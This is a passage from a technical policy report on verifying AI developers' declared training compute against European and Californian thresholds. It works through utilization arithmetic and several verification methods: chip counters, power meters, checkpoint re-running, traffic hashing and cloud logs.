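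The agreement between Microsoft's entry and the notes adds little evidence, since both repeat what Meta disclosed. A mistake in Meta's disclosure would appear in both.

### A cluster near the threshold

The number format can matter a lot when checking a declaration against California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster of 16,384 H100s running for 100 days has a capacity of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a 16-bit format and 2.8 × 10^26 in an 8-bit format. The table shows the utilization that each declaration would imply.

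| Declared compute | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7% | 4% |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 36% | 18% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 71% | 36% |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 143% (impossible) | 71% |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 214% (impossible) | 107% (impossible) |

In a 16-bit format, this cluster almost certainly could not reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. It would need 188 days at an MFU of 40% and a goodput of 95%. In an 8-bit format, it would need a utilization of 36% to finish in 100 days, which is about twice what DeepSeek achieved, although 36% looks ordinary.

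Nvidia's benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B suggests that 36% is possible, at least briefly. A sample log shows 50 steps of 252 texts each, and the last step took 12.8 seconds. The model needs at least 576 H100s, according to Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025). If the test used 576, each chip performed 742 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 75% of the 16-bit peak or 37% of the 8-bit peak. The benchmark can run in either format, but these chips were probably computing in 8 bits, because 75% is far above the MFU of any run described so far.

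A cluster 28 times larger would have to sustain that speed for 100 days, with almost no lost time, to pass the threshold. A verifier can't rule out that it did, but would have good reason to ask for the step times. A verifier who didn't know the format couldn't tell whether reaching 10^26 FLOP was nearly impossible or only ambitious.

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is much easier to judge for a cluster of this size. If the whole cluster worked on one model for 100 days, it would stay below the threshold only if it used less than 7% of its 16-bit peak.

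### How the errors combine

The 145-billion-parameter example shows how much each unknown contributes to the uncertainty. The factors below compare the fastest and slowest plausible values.

| Unknown | Effect on compute in the same number of days |
|---|---|
| Number format (8 or 16 bits) | 1.6 to 2.0 times |
| Overlap (all or nothing hidden) | 1.4 times |
| Recomputation (none or full) | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
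| Layout (two reasonable choices) | 1.1 times |
| Lost time (goodput of 90% or 97%) | 1.08 times |

The first factor assumes that chips reach the same share of their peak speed in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic but still exchange data in 16 bits. This halves computation time and leaves communication time unchanged. The step falls from 10.8 to 7.0 seconds if no communication is hidden behind computation, and from 7.7 to 3.9 seconds if all of it is.

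Average utilization is MFU times goodput, so the effect of lost time multiplies with all the others. Recomputation and overlap together change the step time by a factor of 1.87, slightly less than the product of their separate effects. The layout doesn't widen the range further, because the fastest and slowest steps both use the eight-way layout.

The next table shows how the range shrinks as the verifier learns more. The last column also allows for a 10% error in the formulas in either direction.

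| What the verifier knows | Step time | Highest ÷ lowest compute | With formula error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, days and model | 2.9–10.8 s | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Also the format (16 bits) | 5.8–10.8 s | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Also the recomputation setting (none) | 5.8–7.9 s | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Also the lost time | 5.8–7.9 s | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Also the layout and overlap | one value | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Step times from a reliable log | measured | 1.0 | 1.0 |

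The European Commission accepts an error of 30%, so the true total may be between 0.7 and 1.3 times the declared figure. The highest accepted value is therefore 1.86 times the lowest. For a verifier who knows only the chips, the days and the model, this ratio is more than twice as large. Also knowing the number format and the recomputation setting brings it just below 1.86, provided that someone has measured how fast a single chip computes. If that speed could be anywhere between 40% and 60% of peak, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.4.

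These ranges apply to competent developers with ordinary luck. Either a goodput of 44%, as in OPT's training, or a badly chosen layout would more than double the uncertainty.

Estimates by outsiders are usually less certain still. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it expects the true value to be within a factor of three in 90% of cases. Estimates that assume a typical utilization of 30–50% can receive this label. MedBERT's developers did not report the medical language model's number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports, and estimates of that kind may be off by a factor of 31. Even with a "Confident" estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a model could be above or below the European threshold.

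A log of every step and restart removes most of these errors. Overlap, layout, recomputation and the number format affect compute only through the step time, so the verifier can ignore their separate effects once it has the step times. The verifier can multiply the number of steps by the tokens in each batch and the FLOP per token, which repeats the first estimate with the token count taken from the log. The cost model is still useful for checking the log, since a falsified log might show steps faster than the cluster could have performed them.

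Even with a perfect log, the total depends on how the developer counts attention. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP without the extra attention term, 3.7 × 10^24 with only the comparisons between tokens that the model needs, and 4.1 × 10^24 with every comparison, including those the model ignores. The highest total is 26% above the lowest, which is close to the whole legal tolerance, though none of the three would be a mistake by the developer.

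### Why a low declaration is harder to refute

If a developer declares more compute than its cluster could have supplied, either the declaration is false or the developer used more chips, more time or a faster number format than it reported. A low declaration leaves some capacity unexplained, but that doesn't prove it false, because the chips may have been slow, idle, broken or running other work.

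A credible declaration can imply low utilization. Meta's model card lists 7.0 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.46 million for Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives utilizations of 25% and 14%, compared with 34.5% for the 405B model. Attention explains some of the difference because it is a larger share of the computation in small models. But even counting every comparison between tokens in 8,192-token texts raises the figures only to about 29% and 18%.

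| Llama 3.1 model | Chip-hours | Implied share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.46 million | 14% |
| 70B | 7.0 million | 25% |
| 405B | 30.84 million | 35% |

Engineers may have given the cheaper runs less attention, or those runs' hours may include other work. A rule that treated anything below 20% as evidence of concealment would have flagged the smallest model.

Even when the implied utilization is ordinary, the cluster may have had enough spare compute to train a second model. Suppose a cluster of 16,384 H100s runs for 100 days in a 16-bit format and the developer declares 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The implied utilization is 25%, the same as for Llama 3.1 70B. But at an MFU of 40% and a goodput of 95%, the cluster could have performed 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to train an undeclared model well above the European threshold.

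Scher and Thiergart describe the reverse approach, which they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check the entries, for instance by rerunning parts of the declared work. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

By the hardware formula, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7.0 million H100-hours at 40% of the 16-bit peak. The cluster provides 39.3 million H100-hours in 100 days, so the register would have to account for more than 82% of them to rule out a hidden run that large. If the hidden run could reach 40% of the 8-bit peak, the register would have to cover 91%. The time lost to ordinary failures fits within either margin at a goodput of 95%, but not at the 80% calculated for Meta's fault-tolerant run on 100,000 chips.

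Accounting for chip use is easiest in small clusters. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips had too little capacity for a 16-bit training run above the threshold, so nobody would need to establish how the chips were used hour by hour. This argument fails if DeepSeek had unreported chips or if the run lasted longer than reported.

### When consistent figures are false

A false declaration can pass all four steps of the test if the developer changes the numbers together. Suppose a developer trained a model like Llama 3.1 405B but declared only a quarter of its tokens and chip-hours. The declaration would list 3.9 trillion tokens, 7.71 million chip-hours and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. The implied utilization would still be 34.5%, and the chip-hours would correspond to 16,384 chips running for less than 20 days, which is feasible.

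The size of a published model is harder to fake because anyone can count its parameters, and it helps check the other declared figures. Before training, Meta ran small experiments to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. The fitted curve gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and it gives roughly 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens for a quarter of that compute. With that smaller budget, training 400 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens would have been an odd choice. Meta notes that small departures from the best balance barely affect performance, so this check can catch only large discrepancies.

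A verifier can also compare the declared compute with the model's performance. Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores when it lacks details about the training. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. If a model performed like one trained on four times the declared compute, a verifier would want to know why, but the explanation could be better training data, better methods or learning from a stronger model. Epoch AI therefore compared models from 2024 only with others at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

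Unreported chips cause a similar problem, even when every number about the main cluster is true. A developer could train on a second cluster, or generate training data there, and leave both its hours and its compute out of the declaration. The implied utilization of the main cluster would then look normal. To detect this, the verifier needs records of chips and electricity from outside the declaration.

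An honest developer can also be unsure what to include. DeepSeek's 2.664 million GPU-hours cover only pre-training. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 and post-training took 5,000, which together add almost 5%. DeepSeek states that its totals exclude earlier research and experiments, which included tests of 8-bit training on two smaller models, each with about a trillion tokens. The larger model resembled DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so one such run would have taken about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An 8-bit run and a 16-bit run for comparison on that model alone would add about 8% to the compute of V3's pre-training.

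The Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments, but DeepSeek's tests succeeded and shaped the final run. Whether to count experiments matters less for Llama 3. Meta's experiments to find the best model size used at most 10^22 FLOP per run, so even a hundred runs of that size would add less than 3% to the model's training compute.

Generating synthetic data also took little of Llama 3's compute. In one part of its later training, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt and kept the best. Meta reports over 25 million synthetic examples in the model card. If the 405B model had generated 30 versions of each, at 846 tokens per version (the average Meta reports for its fine-tuning examples), generating them would have taken about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over 1% of pre-training.

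For Llama 4, the equivalent item could take more compute than the training itself. Meta describes a much larger model, Behemoth, as a teacher for Scout and Maverick, and Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced them. If Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and processed each of Maverick's 22 trillion training tokens once to produce predictions for Maverick to learn from, this would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. That is nearly six times as much as training Maverick. Maverick would be above the European threshold if a teacher's predictions count as synthetic data, and at less than a quarter of it if they don't.

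## Measurements and access that narrow the estimate

Step times from a reliable log would remove nearly all the uncertainty in a compute estimate, but the developer usually keeps the log, so the verifier has to decide whether to believe it. Other evidence can come from counters inside the chips, power meters, repeated calculations, network traffic and cloud providers' records.

### Counters inside the chips

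Nvidia's chips do most of their matrix multiplication in specialized units called tensor cores. A counter on the chip records the share of clock cycles in which these units are working, and the chip also reports its clock frequency. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) combines the two readings into a measure called Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU).

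The derivation starts from the chip's peak speed. An H100 has 132 processor units, each of which can do 4,096 tensor-core operations per cycle in 16-bit formats. The tensor cores run at up to 1,830 MHz, so

peak = 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10^9 = 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

If the tensor cores work during a share A of the cycles, and the clock runs at frequency f, the actual speed is about 132 × 4,096 × A × f. Dividing this by the peak leaves

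OFU = A × f / f_max,

where f_max is the tensor cores' highest frequency. If they work half the time and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, OFU is 40%. Other parts of an H100 can run at 1,980 MHz, and a verifier who used that number for f_max would get a result about 8% too low.

The verifier can replace U with OFU in the hardware formula without knowing the model, the layout or how much communication the chips overlapped with computation. The result is hardware FLOP, so it includes recomputation. It also depends on the number format, because OFU is a share of peak speed in the format the chip is using. On an H100, an OFU of 40% means about 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16 bits and twice that in 8 bits.

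OFU also includes some wasted operations. Chips multiply large matrices in tiles, padding incomplete tiles with zeros that they also multiply. For matrices at least 4,096 numbers wide, with sizes in multiples of 128, this padding added 2–3% on average and about 9% at most. Pedersen and colleagues ran 3,500 test multiplications on H100 and GB200 chips, and OFU was typically 1–3 percentage points from the true utilization. After they corrected for padding, at least 95% of the results in every test group were within 2 points.

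Agreement was weaker in real training. The researchers compared OFU with the MFU reported by the training software for 608 jobs, which ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. The averages were 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points within a job. Their correlation was 0.53, rising to 0.78 when the researchers excluded 82 jobs for which the software had miscounted the FLOP. The paper's abstract gives 0.78 for all 608 jobs, which contradicts its results section.

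The researchers found the miscounts by examining the jobs where the two measures disagreed most, so excluding those jobs was bound to improve the correlation. But they also traced each miscount to a specific error. One job on 288 chips reported an MFU of 54.27%, while the counters measured 25.58%. Its mixture-of-experts model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software counted the experts' work as if they received all 2,048. The corrected MFU was 18.45%. A developer who relied on that software could in good faith have declared almost three times the true compute.

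The counter readings were closer to the corrected value but still 39% above it, which is more than the 30% error the European Commission allows. Agreement was better for larger jobs. In each group of jobs with at least 768 chips, the average gap was between 2% and 12% of the group's average MFU.

Recomputation caused a similar discrepancy for an image and video model trained on 256 GB200 chips, where the software reported 26% and the counters showed 34%. Adding recomputed operations to the software's count raised it to 33%. The original 26% was the better figure for a European declaration, which need not include recomputation. A verifier who relied on the counters would have to ask about recomputation before concluding that a developer had declared too little.

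Counters can also support an honest developer's claim that a run was slow. On another job with 256 H100s, someone had left a debugging option on, and OFU rose to 2.5 times its earlier level after the team removed it. The counters showed that the chips had been mostly idle, but the team needed a separate profiler recording to find out why.

All these tests come from Nvidia, which designed the chips and had access to the jobs. An outside verifier would have to trust both Nvidia's counters and the operator who reads them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a check against a dishonest operator would need tamper-resistant readings and monitoring software whose integrity the verifier can confirm, and that neither exists yet.

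### Estimating compute from power

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply can provide evidence that doesn't pass through the operator's software. Converting energy into FLOP is difficult because chips also use energy to move data and to stay switched on.

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tested this on two Nvidia V100s joined by NVLink. The estimator had the form

FLOP = (E − E_memory − E_link − P_fixed × t) / e,

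where E is the energy used above the idle level, E_memory and E_link are the energy for memory traffic and for traffic between the chips, P_fixed is a constant overhead, t is the duration and e is the energy per FLOP. The researcher ran 88 small training workloads, used two thirds of them to fit the constants, and predicted the FLOP of the rest. This was repeated with 200 random splits.

The median error was 15.1% with all three kinds of measurement. Leaving out the traffic between the chips made no difference, and using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%. A small neural network, which also received the traffic data, reduced it to 10.4%.

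This experiment is weak evidence that a verifier could ignore network traffic in a large cluster. The two chips used only data parallelism and sat in the same machine, so there was no tensor-parallel or expert traffic and no network between servers. All the workloads used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. The power readings came from the chips' own sensors, so the experiment did not test an independent meter. Accuracy falls when the operator does not cooperate, and the median error rose to about 25% in the researcher's adversarial tests.

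### How much compute a power reading cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues ask how much undeclared work could have taken place without making the total energy look suspicious. They divide that energy into three parts:

E = r_d × C_d + r_u × C_u + E_0.

C_d and C_u are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, r_d and r_u are the average energy used per operation of each kind, and E_0 is the overhead. The verifier knows E and C_d but can only give ranges for the rest. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, how far the data travel and the chip's voltage.

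An honest run could have used as much as r_d,max × C_d + E_0,max. The verifier can't object to any total below that, so the undeclared work could be as large as

C_u = [(r_d,max − r_d,min) × C_d + (E_0,max − E_0,min)] / r_u,min.

The undeclared work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the chip's capacity in the declared format is C_max and undeclared work can run γ times as fast, then C_u is at most γ × (C_max − C_d). The bound is the smaller of these two limits, divided by C_max.

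In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, declared 16-bit work took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and undeclared work took at least 0.51. Overhead varied by 41 watts. With a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s and γ = 2, the worst case comes when declared work fills 42% of capacity. The energy limit is then 0.42 × 1.09/0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16, and the time limit is 2 × 0.58, also 1.16.

A power reading can't rule out undeclared work of up to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit, since it assumes every unknown takes its least favourable value at once, which may be physically impossible. In a test on a real chip, researchers deliberately got undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity past the check, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

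The bound becomes much tighter if the verifier knows more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Undeclared work not excluded, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy per declared operation, from re-running the work | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work resembles one of two measured transformer blocks | 0.071 |
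| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

All four values are valid only if the meter is perfect and untampered, and the declared work took place. The second row also depends on the verifier knowing the chip's clock frequency during the original run. If the verifier doesn't know the frequency, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for observing the clock is ready for use. They assume the verifier's chips and the developer's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. If the difference were 0.2, the second row would be 0.54.

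The third condition lowers the bound most, but it is an assumption about what the undeclared work is. The researchers measured two versions of a block from one language model and do not claim that all useful work takes as much energy as those blocks.

In 100 days, 16,384 H100s can perform up to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision. If the A100 values applied to them, the strongest bound would leave room for 8 × 10^24 undeclared FLOP, slightly below the European threshold, and the bound in the second row would leave room for nearly 5 × 10^25. This is only an illustration, because the measurements cover one chip model at a nearly constant clock frequency, and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the bound to a cluster. An external meter would also measure the power used by cooling and power conversion, which would widen the range for overhead.

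The two-chip estimator looks far more accurate than the bound because it was fitted to ordinary training runs and then used to predict similar ones, which is an easier task. The bound covers anything the hardware might have done, so it matters most when the verifier has reason to distrust the operator.

### Making the declared work add up

Scher and Thiergart propose a form of compute accounting in which the declared workloads must explain what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to check this with sensors outside the chips.

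| What the verifier measures | What the declared work must explain |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours in use | Declared FLOP divided by the speed an efficient run would reach |
| Hardware FLOP, estimated from power and other readings | Declared FLOP, plus an agreed allowance for recomputation |
| Patterns over time in power use or data traffic | Chip-hours whose pattern matches the declared workload |

The first is the simplest. For each declared workload,

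chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × expected MFU).

The verifier adds these up and compares the sum with the chip-hours the cluster ran. Meters on each server's power supply could show when the chips were active, and cameras and tamper-evident seals could protect the meters.

The result depends on the expected MFU. Baker and colleagues advise the verifier to set it high, so that a developer can't gain hidden chip-hours by running more efficiently than expected. But an honest developer with a slow cluster may then fail the check. Suppose 16,384 H100s run for 100 days at an average of 30% of their 16-bit peak, and the developer declares all 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier expects 40%, the declaration accounts for only 75% of the 39.3 million chip-hours. The remaining 9.8 million would be enough for an undeclared run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

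Communication formulas can reduce this gap. If they show that this model could not have run faster than 33% of peak on this network, the declaration accounts for 91% of the chip-hours. The remaining 9% would allow only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even if a hidden 16-bit run reached 40% of peak. Baker and colleagues suggest this kind of modelling, citing Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. They also suggest that the verifier could help the developer reach the expected efficiency, possibly for payment, since the developer would save money.

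The second method has a similar problem with recomputation. If the chips recomputed the whole forward pass, a verifier who made no allowance for it would find a quarter of the hardware FLOP unexplained. An agreement could forbid recomputation, but this would make training much less efficient on chips with too little memory. The third method needs reference patterns, which the verifier could record by running the declared workload on similar hardware.

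Baker and colleagues propose these methods but do not test them on a cluster. All of the methods require proof that the declared work is real, because a developer could otherwise invent workloads to account for any number of chip-hours.

### Re-running part of the training

A verifier can test whether declared training took place by repeating small parts of it. The developer saves checkpoints during the run and hands over the code and data. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training steps from the first checkpoint in each pair to the second, and compares the result with the saved second checkpoint.

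If a share p of the intervals is false, checking n of them finds at least one false interval with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 5% false intervals, 60 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. Suppose Meta had kept a checkpoint every 7.5 minutes during the 54-day training of Llama 3.1 405B. Repeating 60 of the roughly 10,400 intervals would take about 123,000 chip-hours, or five days on 1,024 similar chips. Storage would be harder, since keeping every 5.7 TB checkpoint would take about 59 petabytes. The developer could save fewer checkpoints, but each interval would then take longer to repeat.

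The repeated result may differ slightly from the original even if the developer was honest, because chips can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which these differences were small compared with the signs of a false record. They also list checks that make records harder to forge, such as requiring a verifiably random order of the training data. Such checks have had only limited testing, and a random order doesn't suit training in which the model generates data as it trains.

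Re-running steps can also replace a predicted step time with a measured one. For the 145-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, the formulas gave anything from 5.8 to 10.8 seconds. Suppose the verifier repeats 50 steps with the developer's original software and settings, and they take 405 seconds. The average is 8.1 seconds, and the MFU is

1.71 × 10^17 / (8.1 × 64 × 989 × 10^12) = 33%.

At this speed, the 64 chips would complete 640,000 steps in 60 days and perform 1.09 × 10^23 model FLOP. With a goodput of 90–97%, the estimate is between 9.8 × 10^22 and 1.06 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 8.2 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 from the formulas alone. The restart log could narrow the estimate further. If step times vary independently by about 5%, the average of 50 steps has a standard error of 0.7%.

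The verifier can run this test on just those 64 chips, because they hold one complete copy of the model and perform all the computation and all the tensor and pipeline traffic of a normal step. In a run with 24 copies on 1,536 chips, the test would miss only the exchange of gradients between copies. That exchange takes about 0.17 seconds by the formula, and a 50% error in that figure would change the step time by only 1%. For Llama 3.1 405B, one copy needs 128 chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a verifier could save money by reproducing single sections of the developer's hardware.

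A small test misses some delays in the full run, such as those caused by stragglers among the other chips or congestion between distant servers. Speed may also change during a run as engineers improve the software or as expert routing shifts, so the verifier should time steps from several stages. The test chips and their network should match the originals.

If the test runs on the developer's own cluster, the verifier has to trust the developer not to change the cluster's speed. Baker and colleagues propose a separate trusted cluster, where the verifier supplies and secures the machines while the developer supervises their use and limits what information leaves the site. The verifier can re-run the declared steps there to confirm them and to check how fast comparable machines perform them. Re-running can't show that the developer's chips did nothing else, so it works best when combined with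 compute accounting.

### Fingerprinting the data that enter and leave

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all data that passes between a data centre and the outside world, without showing it to the verifier. The design uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible.

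A gateway device on the data centre's outside connections calculates a hash of each message and sends only the hashes to the verifier, who records when each one arrives. The developer stores the messages. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the developer must submit the matching messages to a secure facility. Software there confirms that they match and repeats the declared computation to see whether it produces the recorded output. By the sampling formula above, 3,200 random checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if one record in a thousand is false.

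Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so the developer can see exactly what the verifier receives and recalculate the hashes. The device also standardizes packet headers and timing so they can't carry extra information. Normal traffic still runs at close to full speed, unlike under a limit on bandwidth between groups of chips.

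The hashes would help a verifier notice if the results of undeclared work left the site, although they don't measure FLOP. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 GB in a 16-bit format, and moving it out through the gateway would leave records that the developer would have to explain. If the developer kept the model on site and served customers from there, their questions and the model's answers would also pass through the gateway.

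Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, so its accuracy has not yet been measured. They focus on data centres that answer customers' requests and assume someone physically monitors the building to make sure no other connection exists. The developer has to keep all the recorded traffic for as long as the verifier may ask for it. The device does not solve the separate problem of repeating the computations exactly.

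Taps inside the cluster could show more about training itself. In the 145-billion-parameter example with 24 copies, each chip sends about 8.7 GB of gradients per step, so a tap recording these exchanges might let the verifier count the steps. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all traffic between chips would require redesigned hardware, because some connections are proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Taps farther from the chips would be easier to install but would miss traffic inside servers.

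### Auditing cloud allocation logs

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which have their own records of how many chips they assigned to each customer and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026) proposes audits of the capacity that cloud providers allocate to customers. The paper looks for ways to enforce US export controls that could be in use within about a year. It classes these audits as new, rates their effectiveness as medium and describes the access they require as relatively invasive.

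An allocation log would provide N and L from a source other than the developer, which would help detect false declarations that are internally consistent. In the earlier example, the developer declared only a quarter of its tokens and chip-hours. A provider's log would show about 30.8 million chip-hours instead of the declared 7.7 million.

The log doesn't show what the chips did or how efficiently they worked. A customer may leave rented chips idle or use them for experiments that need not be declared. The verifier would also have to find every provider the developer used. A developer with its own data centres would be auditing its own records unless an outsider audited them.

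Avellar and Grunewald's methods rely on the US Bureau of Industry and Security, exporting companies, or independent auditors accredited by the bureau. No such accreditation system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald consider private auditors important because the bureau has a small budget and outdated technology.

### Is this feasible?

After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. They identified a plausible answer to every practical problem they found. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them. Their report is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review.

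Proponents can point out that Nvidia's chips already have the counters and cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. Operators could add power meters and cameras to data centres without replacing the chips. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts.

How much measurement and access a verifier needs depends on its purpose. The European Commission can fine the companies it checks, and it allows an error of 30%. If a developer cooperates, a step log and chip counters should usually be accurate enough to stay within that margin. Rival governments checking a treaty would have to assume that the other side might falsify the log and the counters, and most of the unsolved problems concern that case.

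Developers have good reason to worry about confidentiality, since re-running training requires their code, data and model. Trusted clusters and hashes are meant to keep these from the verifier, but they add equipment that both sides must inspect. Physical measurements can also reveal secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A single energy total reveals much less than a detailed recording, but it also gives the verifier less information about what the chips were doing.

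Tampering is the main objection to anything inside the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who alters a chip during design or manufacture. External devices avoid some of this risk because the verifier can choose simple parts from a trusted supplier. But these devices have to infer the chip's activity from outside, so Baker and colleagues recommend them mainly where a small undeclared share of compute would be tolerable.

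That precision also costs money. Baker and colleagues say that keeping errors small may require a sensor or network tap for every chip. They cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so covering every chip worldwide would take millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be far cheaper but less precise.

None of these measurements reveals a data centre unknown to the verifier, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave that problem out. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of chips from factory to destruction, although it would be hard to find all the chips already sold. Avellar and Grunewald favour estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. They rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, but it gives little information about chips in transit or in storage. They also rate on-site inspections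 as highly effective, but note a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and deceiving inspectors.

People may be the best source on hidden sites. Meta's report on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and Baker and colleagues argue that so many employees would struggle to keep a large violation secret. Interviews and whistleblower protections need no new technology. Both may become less useful if a small, carefully chosen group can do the work, or if AI systems take over more of it.
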